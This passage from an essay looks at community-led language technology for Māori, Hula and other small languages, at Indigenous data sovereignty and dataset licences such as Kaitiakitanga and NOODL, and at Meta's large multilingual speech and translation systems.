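Te Hiku Media uses the recogniser on its own archive and offers it to the public as an online transcription service, Kaituhi. A phone app called Rongo gives learners feedback on their pronunciation. The station's engineers have also built a synthetic Māori voice. In 2023, according to Te Puni Kōkiri, the Māori development ministry, they studied how to make one for people who speak through communication devices. About 20 Māori radio stations share Whare Kōrero, the station's platform for recordings and broadcasts.

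Other institutions also use the tools. In *Towards Automatic Marking of Pepeha*, Watson, Allen and colleagues (2023) used a Te Hiku Media program to score recordings of 304 people giving a pepeha, a short formulaic speech, and compared its scores with those of trained markers. RNZ, the national public broadcaster, opened part of its archive to train the recogniser and planned to use the resulting tools in its own work, under a deal announced in its *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024). The parties agreed that nobody would make money from access to the recordings.

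These are real uses, but it is harder to tell how many people benefit. The yearly updates in *Data Science platform*, a page from New Zealand's business and innovation ministry (MBIE), mention getting tools "into the hands of users" but don't give the number of users or the hours of transcription the recogniser has saved.

The state has paid for much of this work. Ka Hao, a government fund, backed the first recogniser in 2018. The following year the ministry awarded NZ$13 million for Papa Reo, a seven-year programme to build language tools for Māori, New Zealand English and other Pacific languages, as *Partnership for Papa Reo* (2019) by the data science company Dragonfly reports. Dragonfly worked with Te Hiku Media on the technology. Papa Reo was the only programme in its funding round not led by a university. The ministry later added nearly NZ$1 million for two years of work on climate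 information in Māori.

In 2026, Te Hiku Media is still developing these tools. It is also working on a pronunciation coach with the University of Auckland, whose *AI tool to improve te reo Māori pronunciation gets $1m boost* (2025) announced a three-year grant for the project. But Papa Reo's funding ends in 2027, and state support for Māori broadcasting has been unsteady. A national radio news service in Māori was due to stop on 31 March 2026, after nearly two decades. In Scoop's *Disgraceful Decision*, Matthew Tukaki called this "outright cancellation", while the funding agency, Te Māngai Pāho, blamed a 25% cut in its budget.

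Te Hiku Media controls its archive and software, but it still depends on budgets that others set. It runs one of six regional newsrooms that supply stories to a new national service, and the funding agency Te Māngai Pāho approved up to NZ$850,000 for that newsroom. The May 2026 budget gave Māori broadcasting NZ$48 million over four years. This averages NZ$12 million a year, less than the NZ$16 million annual shortfall that The Spinoff says Te Māngai Pāho was facing.

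### Vavanagi and the Hula language

Vavanagi started with far less money. It is a website where Hula speakers translate English sentences and record themselves. Hula is a language of Papua New Guinea's Central Province with about 10,000 speakers. Olewale, Merx and Vylomova (2026) describe in *Vavanagi* how the site grew out of a WhatsApp community with groups for canoe racing, church, history and language. Members of the language group were discussing the long effort to translate the Bible into Hula and wondered if AI could speed it up. A member who had a technical background but was not a web developer built the site using AI coding tools.

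The work has four stages:

1. An administrator uploads English sentences.
2. Translators, who are members of the WhatsApp group, type them in Hula and can add a recording.
3. Four reviewers, who are the group's administrators, check that each translation is clear, culturally appropriate and consistent with the others. If they find a problem, they leave a comment so that somebody can improve the translation.
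4. The administrator exports the approved sentences.

By the time of the paper, 77 translators had produced 12,124 pairs of sentences containing 9,556 different Hula words. They finished the first 2,000 sentences in two weeks and the next 1,500 in three days. Reviewers approved 91% at the first attempt. This might mean the translations were good, the sentences were easy (half had eight words or fewer), or the reviewers were lenient. An independent check of a few hundred pairs would help distinguish these explanations.

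Villagers do most of the translation and earn 0.10 Papua New Guinean kina per sentence. Hula people in towns fund these payments, giving between 10 and 100 kina each. They may rarely speak the language at home but have more money to spare. At the current rate, payments for the whole collection would have totalled about 1,200 kina. The technology cost less than US$20.

So far the team has produced a collection of sentences and a way of organising volunteers. Nobody has yet trained a machine translation system or speech recogniser on the data. The team plans to build the translation system first and then the recogniser, aiming for an app that people could speak to at the market. Only eight translators answered the survey, and they rated their wish to use the platform often at an average of 3.4 out of 5.

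Vavanagi is a counterexample to Bird's default of building translation only for contact and institutional languages. Hula is a small language under pressure from Tok Pisin, a nationwide creole that teenagers in the village often speak among themselves. Yet Hula speakers chose to collect text for machine translation, the field's usual product. They first wanted it for translating the Bible, which a critic might regard as a legacy of the missions. Táíwò's argument about agency fits this case well, since nobody had to persuade the group that the Bible or AI belonged to them.

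Because contributors translate English prompts, the collection may contain little about Hula life and many sentences that follow English too closely. The method also leaves out elders who don't write Hula comfortably. The team wants to let them answer aloud while younger people transcribe, which could give both groups a reason to talk. It also hopes to collect songs, place names and oral histories.

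### Degrees of community involvement

Projects in which a researcher holds one meeting and projects that speakers run entirely can both call themselves "community-based". Olewale and colleagues therefore ask who started a project, who designed it, who runs the daily work and who controls the data. They use the answers to define five levels:

1. Outsiders consult the community but do the work themselves.
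2. Community members contribute data or opinions, while outsiders plan and control the project.
3. Community members run the daily work to a design from outside.
4. The idea comes from outside, but the community's priorities substantially change the aims, methods and results.
5. The community starts, designs, runs and governs the project.

They put Vavanagi at level 5. Of six earlier projects, they put work on Aromanian and Khinalug at level 2, on Meher and Woirata at level 3, and on Tsuut'ina, Ladin and Nafsan at level 4. They think Vavanagi is the first community-led language technology project for a language of Hula's size. Whether it is the first depends on what counts as technology, since Williams's community had already adapted a typewriter to its language.

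The four questions are more informative than the single level. The Tsuut'ina and Ladin projects both get a 4, but outsiders started the Tsuut'ina project, while the Ladin project was started jointly and community members ran its daily work. The scale also leaves out funding. Te Hiku Media would probably reach level 5, though the government could end much of its work by not renewing a grant.

The scale also does not measure accountability within a community. Trustees represent the five tribes at Te Hiku Media. Vavanagi's reviewers hold their positions because they run a WhatsApp group, and Olewale and colleagues describe no procedure for replacing them. That may be fine for a friendly project with 77 translators, but it could cause trouble if people disagreed about spelling or whether to sell the data.

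"Community" can also mean a community of researchers. Masakhane, a network of people who work on African languages, has produced translation data for more than 30 of them. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) values it mainly for building shared resources and treating speakers as experts. A project run by the speakers of one language is different because those speakers could collectively stop it.

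### When the project starts outside

Projects that outsiders start can also give speakers considerable control. One example is Google's work on speech recognition for Aboriginal English, a contact language of the kind Bird recommends. According to *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English*, the project pays its speakers, employs Indigenous staff to lead the recording sessions, and uses prompts that an Indigenous-owned consultancy wrote. Google doesn't own the recordings. An Indigenous committee advises the project but may not have the power to stop it.

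| | Te Hiku Media | Vavanagi | Google's Aboriginal English project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the goal? | Elders chose the digital course, and staff chose to build a recogniser | Members of a WhatsApp language group | People outside the community, with Indigenous advisers |
| Who gets paid? | Staff, plus a prize for one group of readers | Village translators, per sentence | Speakers and Indigenous staff |
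| Who holds the data? | The broadcaster, as guardian | The community, on a commercial cloud service | Google doesn't own it, and Indigenous advisers guide its governance |
| Who uses the result? | The station, learners, other broadcasters | Nobody yet, apart from the contributors | Aboriginal English speakers and other people, if Google releases it |
| Who maintains it? | Paid staff, largely with state money | Mainly one technical member and the volunteers | Presumably Google |

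The table doesn't show a simple advantage for community-run projects. Google's project pays each speaker, while most people in Te Hiku Media's contest got only a chance at a prize for their group. They may well have preferred that, since their own people would own the product, and payment matters more when somebody else gets it.

Community-run projects give communities more control over the goal. Google's advisers can improve a speech recogniser for Aboriginal English, but the project's goal was set before they joined. The Hula speakers who run Vavanagi could have decided to spend their money on printed books instead. However, Vavanagi depends on one technical member for maintenance, and the platform could stall if that person lost interest or got a demanding job.

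The University of Waikato's synthetic Māori voice is an intermediate case, because Google funded the work but didn't control it. According to the Waikato Herald, the computer scientist Te Taka Keegan received an award from Google that he hadn't applied for. It came without restrictions, and his team chose to make a voice for the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect, using a method that other tribes could adapt. An article republished by Telkom University (2026) reports that they needed less than eight hours of good recordings and that the voice can run offline on a local machine.

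Large companies can also reach people a local tool may never reach. Tukaki's *#tereo* reported in July 2026 that Google Maps would soon pronounce Māori place names more accurately, after Google worked with the Māori Language Commission. Drivers who would never download Rongo will hear those names. But the community has less control, because Google decides how long to keep the feature and whether to extend it beyond place names.

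### What successful projects can prove

Te Hiku Media has shown that a tribal broadcaster can build and maintain a good speech recogniser, and Vavanagi has shown that a language group can collect 12,000 translations for very little money. These projects disprove claims that such work is impossible, but they don't show how often it succeeds.

Published accounts can make community projects look more successful than they are, because projects that fade away leave few accounts. The money has gone, the people are busy, and an honest report might embarrass a relative or reopen a quarrel. Researchers have some reason to publish a failure, as Le Ferrand and colleagues did with their word-spotting app, but a volunteer in a village has almost none. Suppose 100 communities start a project and 10 succeed. If eight of the successful teams and two of the other 90 publish accounts, someone who reads all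 ten will find a success rate of 80%, when the true rate is 10%.

This gap also makes it hard to tell which features cause success. Both teams credit trust and local leadership, which probably helped. But a project that split its community may also have begun with respected elders and a good agreement. To find out, somebody would have to list projects when they begin, perhaps from a funder's records, and ask five years later who still uses the tool, who has left and why. Funders are well placed to do this because they know about the projects that never produced a paper.

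Claims that the model is spreading call for the same caution. Keoni Mahelona, Te Hiku Media's chief technology officer, told NVIDIA that its work has prompted Native Hawaiians and Mohawk people in Canada to develop similar speech recognisers. This is evidence that other communities want to try the approach, but whether it transfers will be clearer once those recognisers have been in use for a few years.

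### Conditions that other languages may lack

Te Hiku Media could draw on a standard Māori spelling, a large archive, many willing readers and state funding for Māori broadcasting. Its method depended on the standard spelling because 2,500 people had to read the same written phrases and engineers had to score the results. Many oral languages have no standard spelling, and a community with several competing spellings would first have to choose one or find a way to convert between them.

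The number of speakers matters just as much, because this method could work for a language with tens of thousands of speakers but not for one with a few dozen. If 50 speakers each read for seven minutes, the contest produces about six hours of speech. To match the Māori total, each would have to read for more than six hours, and many of them may be elderly or unable to read the language.

Vavanagi began without a broadcaster, so one isn't strictly necessary. But Hula speakers had an organised WhatsApp community, members in town with spare income, and enough people who could write the language. They also haven't built a speech recogniser yet, so their work isn't evidence that one can be built without an archive. Te Hiku Media's archive has recordings of native speakers born as early as the late 19th century, which no contest today could collect.

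Some technical requirements have become easier to meet, so a community with a few thousand speakers can now attempt projects that only a funded organisation could have attempted in 2018. The Waikato voice needed only a few hours of recordings. Researchers trained a recogniser for Cook Islands Māori, which has about 22,000 speakers, on four hours of transcribed speech and got a word error rate of about 18%. AI coding tools let one Hula speaker do work that might previously have needed a hired developer.

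These projects still need money to pay people. Leoni and colleagues needed specialists who could hear that the dialect was wrong even though the error rate had fallen. A small community may have only two or three such people, and they are often also its teachers. A funder that wants to repeat Te Hiku Media's success would probably do better to pay such specialists for ten years than to buy eight more of the processors the station uses to train its models.

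## Who controls language data

Te Hiku Media's promise to guard people's recordings without owning them is part of a wider movement for Indigenous data sovereignty. The movement holds that Indigenous peoples have authority over data about them, including recordings and texts of their languages. "Data sovereignty" usually means that data falls under the laws of the country where it is stored. Indigenous data sovereignty gives authority to a people rather than a state, wherever the data is stored.

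### What the principles claim

The best-known rules are the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published in 2019. The alliance wrote them partly in answer to the FAIR principles, which ask researchers to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR concerns how easily people can use data, while CARE concerns who benefits and who decides:

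1. Collective benefit means that the people the data comes from gain from it as a group.
2. Authority to control means that they can govern how others collect, keep and use it.
3. Responsibility means that researchers have to show how their use of the data supports those people.
4. Ethics means that people's rights and wellbeing come first at every stage, including later reuse.

A hundred hours of neatly labelled ceremonial songs on a public server could satisfy FAIR completely and still violate CARE.

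Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori data sovereignty network, has six principles, which Dev Academy's *A Te Ao Māori Lens on Data Sovereignty* translates as authority, relationships, obligations, collective benefit, reciprocity and guardianship. The network counts information from Māori people or about their language as Māori data, including a recording of someone reading a shopping list in Māori.

*Respectful Handling of Data*, a course page, quotes a rule that free, prior and informed consent should underpin all use of Māori data, and that stronger governance should make up for less definite consent. This rule is especially useful for old recordings. An elder who agreed to a radio interview in 1991 could not have agreed to the tape's use in speech recognition. The broadcaster may still be able to use it that way, but this use would need closer oversight than if the tape had been made last year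 and the elder had been told clearly how it would be used.

The network also holds that a group's rights sometimes prevail over an individual's. This principle is relevant to the young woman who wants to give a company a thousand hours of her own speech, but it doesn't settle her case because it doesn't specify when the group's rights should prevail.

In its 2018 principles, the Australian collective Maiam nayri Wingara claims Indigenous control over data from creation to publication and asks for data detailed enough to help a single community govern itself. Communities may also refuse to take part in projects that don't meet the principles. Cooper and colleagues compared these principles with two other sets and found four shared concerns: respect for different values, long-term relationships, shared control, and a fair division of benefits.

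The principles concern obtaining data as much as restricting it. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, reports that the 2018 census missed nearly a third of Māori. During the pandemic, tribes used a new data platform to see vaccination rates by neighbourhood and decide where to send their own teams. The equivalent for language would be an archive that gives a community copies of the recordings of its elders.

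Specialists wrote most of these rules, so the rules are better evidence of what Indigenous data experts claim than of what most speakers want. They do have wider support in New Zealand, where, according to Kukutai, the national forum of tribal leaders also regards data as a *taonga*, or treasure. But the principles are so general that a council and a company could both sincerely accept CARE and still disagree about the terms of a contract.

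### A say in how others describe a people

*IKTRACE* (Azin, Caudill and colleagues, 2026) reports on a project that included a workshop on muskoxen and genetics in Cambridge Bay, Nunavut, in northern Canada. The project's Inuit partners gave priority to preserving Inuinnaqtun, an endangered variety of the Inuit language, and to proper credit, for instance for an Elder who coins a new term. They also asserted a broader right to control how they are "positioned" when others write about their knowledge and language.

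The team built software to study this positioning in 417 public documents on the Canadian Arctic, about 31,000 pages. One part searches for sentences that resemble sample phrases, to separate passages where communities contribute knowledge from passages where things merely happen to them. Inuit partners helped define the subject categories, but two professors and a doctoral student who work closely with Indigenous communities checked a sample of these matches. The team leaves validation by communities for later, so the software doesn't yet give Inuit the say they asked for.

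The claim needs some limits. Crediting the Elder takes a researcher almost no effort, and letting a community correct mistakes before publication improves the work. A veto over every description would be much harder to accept, because historians must be able to write critically about Indigenous organisations, just as they can about governments. A right to see and answer a description would address much of the Inuit concern without a veto.

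### Guardianship and the Kaitiakitanga licence

The Māori word *kaitiakitanga* means roughly "guardianship". *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* traces it to *tiaki*, to care for or keep watch over. While an owner can usually sell, lock away or destroy a thing, a guardian looks after it on behalf of other people, who in Māori thought include ancestors and descendants. On this view, having a recording of an elder doesn't entitle the broadcaster Te Hiku Media to sell it. Azin and colleagues note that Te Hiku Media has turned down companies' offers to buy its recordings.

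A guardian also shouldn't keep everything secret. In its account, the broadcaster warns that communities sometimes withhold knowledge for fear that outsiders will exploit it, which prevents their own members from learning it.

The broadcaster Te Hiku Media has a separate version of the Kaitiakitanga licence for each of its tools. The pronunciation app Rongo keeps a learner's recordings on her phone unless she chooses to share them. If she does, Te Hiku Media becomes their guardian and may use them to improve its models. But someone who uploads a family interview to the transcription service Kaituhi remains the interview's guardian.

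The strictest rules apply to the programming interface that lets other software use the recogniser. Under Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, guardianship extends to the models and tools built from the data. Kukutai lists the prohibited uses, which include surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data and building collections of Māori text or speech. Anyone who wants access must first sign a legally binding agreement.

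These terms can also restrict Māori users. Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License* prohibits any attempt to build Māori datasets or language models with the service. This covers a Māori school that wants to transcribe its own recordings and train its own program, as well as the obvious target, a foreign company. The school could ask for permission, and Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) promises priority to Indigenous communities, but the decision would still be made by a broadcaster that belongs to five particular tribes.

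The broadcaster also describes the licence as "living" and reserves the right to change it. That makes sense for a guardian who can't foresee new technologies, but developers may hesitate to build products on terms that could change.

### Two African licences

Legal scholars Chijioke Okorie and Melissa Omino developed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, or NOODL, in 2024 for African datasets. It looks like an ordinary open licence, except that it has different terms for users in richer countries. The South African company Lelapa AI then drew on it for the Esethu licence, part of its Esethu Framework for collecting and sustaining datasets. The three licences compare as follows:

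| | Kaitiakitanga | NOODL | Esethu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use the data? | People whose requests Te Hiku Media approves under Māori custom | Anyone, on terms that depend on the user's country | Anyone, on terms that differ between Africa and everywhere else |
| Who pays? | No standard fee, but benefits should return to the source | Users from high-income countries, in money or in another form | Presumably users outside Africa |
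| Who decides? | Te Hiku Media, as guardian | The dataset's provider, ideally with the speakers | Presumably the dataset's provider |
| What happens on breach? | For the interface, Te Hiku Media can enforce the signed agreement | Permission ends, but the user can regain it by correcting the breach within 30 days | Presumably permission ends |

The main difference is that Te Hiku Media judges each request for its data, while the African licences set most of the terms in advance. Te Hiku Media can therefore consider an applicant's purpose and reputation. Setting terms in advance saves everyone work, but the same terms apply to considerate and careless foreign universities.

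### A request for 300 hours of speech

Suppose a company in California wants 300 hours of recordings in a Kenyan language, about as much as Te Hiku Media's contest produced. A Kenyan university holds them under NOODL. CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, from the Kenyan research centre that helped develop the licence, explains its clauses. Under them, the request would go roughly like this:

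1. The company works out which terms apply. The World Bank classes the United States as a high-income country, so the company owes a benefit. A developer in Kenya or Nigeria wouldn't.
2. The university names the benefit, because the licence sets no price. Say it holds a workshop with the speakers, who ask for $30,000, or $100 an hour, and two years' free use of the finished recogniser in local clinics.
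3. The company pays before it uses the data. It can't provide the clinics' free access yet, since the recogniser doesn't exist, so the university needs a separate signed promise for that part.
4. The company credits the dataset's creators. If it shares a modified version of the recordings, it has to pass on the licence's conditions.
5. If the company starts training without paying, its permission ends automatically. It can regain the permission by correcting the breach within 30 days.

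The clinics' promise would matter because the sharing condition may not cover a trained recogniser. The condition covers "adapted material", which means material derived from the data in a way that needs the provider's permission, and whether a recogniser counts is a difficult legal question. If it doesn't, the company can keep the recogniser secret and charge the speakers whatever it likes. A university that asked only for the $30,000 would then have no say in the price.

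The result also depends on where the company is. Tarkowski (2026), in *NOODL An experiment in equitable data licensing*, points out that the duty to provide a benefit doesn't apply to China, because the World Bank didn't class it as high-income. A company in Shenzhen could therefore use the same 300 hours without providing a benefit. If China moved into the high-income group, its users would have a five-year grace period. Esethu avoids this problem by treating everyone outside Africa alike, but a developer in Bolivia then faces the same terms as one in California.

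The licence might also keep a Kenyan startup from selling its product at home. Okorie and Omino (2025), in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, write that users in developing countries may sell what they make from the data only outside Africa and the developing world. The aim is to stop people from selling a community its own language, but a startup that can't charge customers in Nairobi may not last long enough to help them. Tarkowski, a sympathetic analyst, finds no general restriction on commercial use in the licence. Because he and the licence's designers describe this point so differently, a startup would need a lawyer before relying on either reading.

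By April 2026, NOODL covered one dataset, a collection of speech in Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about five million speakers. Lilian Wanzare's team at Maseno University held workshops for people who had helped create it, and the participants chose the licence. This is good evidence that some contributors prefer such terms once they understand the options, but it comes from only one group. The licence also doesn't require a provider to consult anyone. Tarkowski wrote his analysis for the Mozilla Foundation, which had supported NOODL's development, so his criticisms are more persuasive than his praise.

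### The dispute over open data

Some advocates of open data objected to NOODL because they thought it would restrict access to a shared resource. An open licence, as usually defined, gives everyone the same permissions, and its supporters have good reasons to want that.

Outsiders can check and improve open data. Marivate (2026), in *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation*, mentions a 2024 project that corrected a widely used translation dataset for African languages. Outsiders can't correct Bird's private transcripts in this way. Openness also lets a student with no money or contacts start work immediately, and if a university loses its only server, copies elsewhere survive.

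Controlling data also takes time. Te Hiku Media admits that its small team can't answer every request, and Marivate writes that fair governance takes so much time and trust that datasets grow more slowly. Marivate works partly for Lelapa AI, so he isn't writing as an opponent of such governance. He also describes large amounts of African language material that sit unused in physical archives or unusable digital formats. For that material, lack of access may be a bigger problem than exploitation.

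Okorie and Omino argue against uniform openness with a story based on their conversations with African researchers. Four friends and their collaborators produce data for 20 languages. Their funder releases it under CC0, a Creative Commons tool that gives up all rights. A global technology company uses the data to build a translation tool, then charges more than local schools and startups can afford, and the contributors feel betrayed.

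Open release may not have caused the harm in this story. The friends still have their data, and if the company had ignored it, the schools would have had no tool. But by releasing the data openly, the friends lost their chance to bargain for affordable access. Tarkowski describes a second mechanism, in which a company with plenty of computing power reaches the market first and leaves no room for a local product. Both mechanisms are plausible, though an invented story isn't evidence of how often they occur. Creative Commons has heard similar concerns in its own discussions about African datasets, so the worry isn't limited to NOODL's designers.

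Open release is also permanent, whereas a community can publish private recordings later, so people who are unsure have a strong reason to wait. Waiting also has risks, because tapes decay and the people who can explain them die, but a community can digitise and label its tapes without publishing them.

Both sides can sometimes get much of what they want. A community with 300 hours of recordings could publish two of them for testing, with the speakers' agreement, and keep the rest. Outsiders could then measure a speech recogniser's errors but would have little to train on. Tarkowski places NOODL within a "data commons" approach, in which people share as much as possible and restrict only what they need to. A commons still needs an accountable body to decide which restrictions are necessary.

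Funders often choose the licence for a dataset before anyone else can. According to Tarkowski, funders of African datasets typically require release under CC0. Okorie, who ran workshops on licensing, found that many NLP researchers used open licences without fully understanding them. Okorie and Omino ask funders to let grantees choose a licence. That seems right whichever side has the better argument about openness, since speakers can't meaningfully agree to open release if the funder has already required it.

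### What copyright leaves out

A licence is permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. Okorie and Omino quote an English judgment from the 1670s to this effect. The main legal weakness of these licences follows from this definition. If the law already allows a company to use the data, the company doesn't need permission and can ignore the licence's conditions.

Copyright usually protects works by identifiable authors for a limited time. It doesn't cover the words and grammar of a language. A creation story that a people has told for centuries may have no author a court would recognise, or may be too old to protect. The legal rights in a recording often belong to whoever made it. A university that recorded an elder's stories may therefore be able to license the tape, while the elder's community has no rights in it.

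Even when copyright applies, there are exceptions. Creative Commons states that its licences don't govern uses for which the law requires no permission, and the same reasoning limits any licence that rests on copyright. Japan and Singapore, for example, have broad exceptions for data analysis. A company that trains a model there may not need to accept NOODL's terms.

New Zealand, where Māori data sovereignty is perhaps most developed, recognises the Māori language in law as a treasure that belongs to the Māori people. But as Kukutai explains, it has no Māori data sovereignty law, and its Privacy Act doesn't recognise privacy rights held by a group. If a company learns a tribe's dialect from a thousand people who each consented, the tribe can't use the act to complain, although a person can complain about misuse of her own recording.

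A signed contract avoids some of these problems, because a company can promise to follow rules that copyright wouldn't impose on it. Te Hiku Media keeps the data itself and requires a signature for access to its interface, and it therefore has stronger protection than a notice attached to a public file would give. However, a contract binds only those who sign it. If a customer leaks recordings to another company, Te Hiku Media can sue the customer but may have no claim against the other company.

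To enforce a dataset's terms, somebody has to discover the breach and pay for a lawyer. Okorie and Omino concede that once a dataset is public, its providers may be unable to trace people who break the terms, let alone pursue them. They propose that governments set and enforce a standard for how AI developers use other people's data. A government agency could at least demand a company's training records, which a Kenyan university can't easily do in California. But some of these governments have a poor record of protecting Indigenous languages, so communities may not want to rely on them alone.

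### Data that has already spread

Communities have mostly had to rely on persuasion to influence how people use material already in public collections. One method is the Traditional Knowledge label, a digital tag that explains where an item came from and how the community wants people to treat it. The Library of Congress displays these labels with 1890 wax cylinder recordings of the Passamaquoddy people of north-eastern North America. The labels have no legal force. Kukutai writes that they help institutions that want to do the right thing, but they do little to prevent a program from downloading the audio and discarding the label.

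The Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which covers a family of North American languages, prohibits unauthorised data mining. In one case, according to Azin and colleagues, it demanded that AI repositories delete improperly extracted data. A repository that complies with such a demand still can't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

Removing data from a trained model is even harder. Different recordings change the same parameters, so an engineer can't simply find the elder's story and erase it. The reliable remedy is to retrain the model without the disputed data, which may cost millions of dollars for a large system. Researchers have developed cheaper methods called "machine unlearning", but it is difficult to prove that these methods remove all of the data's influence.

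Withdrawal is possible if someone has the power to enforce it. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app company Everalbum to delete models it had trained on users' photos, because it had misled them about its use of facial recognition. The order relied on consumer protection law, not on any right of the group the photos came from. A community without a regulator's support could write a similar remedy into its contract. The company would have to record which models it trained on the community's recordings, let an auditor inspect those records, and delete the models if it broke the agreement. Few companies would accept this for a large general model trained on thousands of other datasets. A company that wants 300 hours of recordings for a single speech recogniser might well accept, since it could rebuild that model without losing anything else.

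## Large multilingual systems and the people whose languages they cover

A contract can protect recordings that a community still holds, but it does little to protect speech and text already on the web. Large companies have used such material, along with Bible translations and recordings they paid for, to build systems that each cover hundreds or thousands of languages. In *Omnilingual ASR*, Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025) describe a speech recogniser that Meta released for more than 1,600 languages, over 500 of which had never had one. They also argue that companies should build such systems.

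### Why companies train one model on many languages

Keren and colleagues argue that leaving a language out is also a decision, and a harmful one. Without a speech recogniser, people can't search a community's recorded stories and speeches by word, and its speakers don't have the dictation and subtitles that English speakers have. Keren and colleagues add that young people may turn to a language their phones support. Measuring error rates can't test that last claim, because it concerns how people choose between languages.

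The paper cites Bird and Cooper and colleagues on the danger of taking data and giving little back. It argues that some researchers now avoid small languages for fear of doing wrong, and that working with speakers is a better response than withdrawing. This argument has some force, because if every language needed the extra year that Bird allows for building relationships, 1,600 languages would take 1,600 years of researchers' time.

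The technical case is that languages have a lot in common, so a program can learn part of one from another. Meta's engineers built the recogniser roughly like this:

1. They trained a program on about 4.3 million hours of speech without transcripts, most of it in 1,239 identified languages. The program learned to tell speech sounds apart.
2. They added transcribed speech and trained the same parameters on all the languages together, so that a sound learned from one language helped with others.
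3. They replayed the smaller collections more often, so that the large languages didn't crowd them out.

The third step uses a simple formula. If a language has $n$ of the $N$ hours in a collection, the training procedure picks it with a probability $p$ that depends on a chosen number $\beta$:

$$p \propto \left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\beta}$$

If one language has 10,000 hours of training data and another has 10, the second gets about 0.1% of the training with $\beta = 1$, about 3% with $\beta = 0.5$, and half with $\beta = 0$. In Meta's tests, lower values of $\beta$ reduced errors in languages with little data.

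To see how much the program could learn from other languages, Keren and colleagues left 32 languages out of its training. When they then gave it ten transcribed examples of a language, it got 14.4% of the characters wrong, compared with 26.3% for the best version without examples. German was one of the 32. For "was kommt als nächstes" ("what comes next"), a version without examples wrote "vas komt als nekstes", which roughly matches the sound. With examples, the program was only one letter short of the correct spelling. It had learned the sounds from other languages, but it needed some German to get close to the spelling.

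Small languages don't all gain equally from large multilingual systems. In *Omnilingual MT*, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) describe Meta's newest translation system, which does surprisingly well in some languages with fewer than 1,000 translated sentences. They suspect that these languages are close relatives of large ones. If so, a regional relative of Spanish would probably gain much more than Kunwinjku.

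### Speech recognition for 1,600 languages

When OpenAI released Whisper in September 2022, a single speech recogniser that handled 99 languages was remarkable. Meta's newer system is far better on most of them. In a test on 81 languages that Whisper covers, Whisper large-v3 got 22.6% of characters wrong on average, compared with 5.6% for Meta's best model. Whisper did slightly better on a test of eight widely spoken languages.

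These are character error rates, which work like word error rates but count letters instead of words. They make transcripts seem more readable than they are. If errors fell at random, a 10% rate would put at least one error in about 41% of five-letter words and 79% of fifteen-letter words. Real errors tend to cluster, so fewer words are affected, but a transcript with that error rate still needs correcting.

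Meta's model got fewer than 10% of characters wrong in most languages, but mainly in those with at least ten hours of transcribed speech:

| Transcribed speech for training | Languages | Error rate below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 hours | 249 | 236 (95%) |
| 10 to 50 hours | 881 | 841 (95%) |
| Less than 10 hours | 546 | 195 (36%) |

Even a recogniser that scores well on a language it covers may transcribe conversation poorly, because most older collections contain clean recordings of people reading aloud, often from religious texts. Meta therefore paid people to talk freely about questions such as whether a few close friends are better than many acquaintances. In the thirteen languages that were also in the older collections, a model trained only on the older material got 39.5% of characters wrong on the new recordings. With the new kind of speech added to its training, it got 11.5%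 wrong.

Keren and colleagues also adapted small versions of the model to 11 languages, using five to ten hours of data for each. In six of them, the small version made fewer errors than the largest multilingual model, which is more than 20 times its size. For Puno Quechua, from Peru, the large model was slightly better, but both got fewer than 2% of characters wrong. The small versions run on modest computers, and they started from what the big model had learned. A community could therefore build its own model from a company's free one, if it doesn't object to how the company got the data.

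The system still leaves out many of the languages Bird writes about. Meta included only those with an established writing system.

### Translation from and into small languages

Engineers used to expect that each language they added would make a translation model worse at the others. Meta's *No Language Left Behind* (2022) showed that a model could cover about 200 languages and largely avoid this problem. The paper acknowledges that such a model might have downsides for the groups it was meant to help.

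Its successor covers 1,600 languages and relies heavily on the Bible, which exists in more than 2,000 languages and has numbered verses that are easy to match. Alastruey and colleagues kept back the Gospel of John as a test. They estimated that translation into English was "passable", meaning that it conveyed the core meaning of most sentences, for 440 languages, up from 221 for the 2022 system almost four years earlier. But both systems reached "good" in only about 130 languages.

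Translating into a small language is harder. People who knew the languages scored translations from 1 to 5 for 57 language pairs. Meta's system averaged 3.38 and the best openly available rival averaged 2.67. The scores for translation from larger languages into smaller ones were 2.99 and 1.61. This was the biggest improvement, but 2.99 is still well short of the 4 that Alastruey and colleagues call "really good". Translation from Spanish into a variety of Mixtec improved greatly, yet most translations into Tzotzil, a Maya language, got the lowest possible score. The comparison leaves out commercial chatbots, so it doesn't show how well the newest ones would do.

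A model trained mostly on scripture will also tend to write in a scriptural style. Alastruey and colleagues warn that the wording of scripture is often old and formal, and they added other text to offset this. Their scores on Bible text probably overstate how well their model would work in a clinic or a shop.

### A language missing from the lists

In *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu*, Carraro, Zevallos and colleagues (2026) built a translator for Nheengatu, a language of the Brazilian Amazon with 6,000 to 10,000 speakers. Jesuit missions spread the language through the region, and the colonial authorities banned it in 1757. It has been an official language of one mostly Indigenous municipality since 2002. In August 2026 it was still missing from Google Translate, *No Language Left Behind* and the 1,600 languages that Meta covers.

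Carraro and colleagues argue that a language can appear on such a list without its speakers being served. They built their own translator by adapting the *No Language Left Behind* model, which shows that languages missing from the list can also benefit. That model remains the strongest starting point for translating into Indigenous languages. *Improving Indigenous Language Machine Translation with Synthetic Data and Language-Specific Preprocessing* (2026) reports that the top entries in a 2023 contest for languages of the Americas mostly relied on models of this kind.

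The team collected about 14,500 sentence pairs, many from Brazil's constitution, which 15 Indigenous translators had spent two years translating into Nheengatu. On a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a human translation, the system scored about 32 on new articles of the constitution, 64 on short dictionary sentences and 46 on conversation. Adding data that included transcribed conversation had raised the conversation score by at least 24 points and left the written scores almost unchanged. A larger model improved translation into Portuguese, but it didn't help with translating legal text or speech into Nheengatu. Those tasks needed more Nheengatu data, which only speakers can supply.

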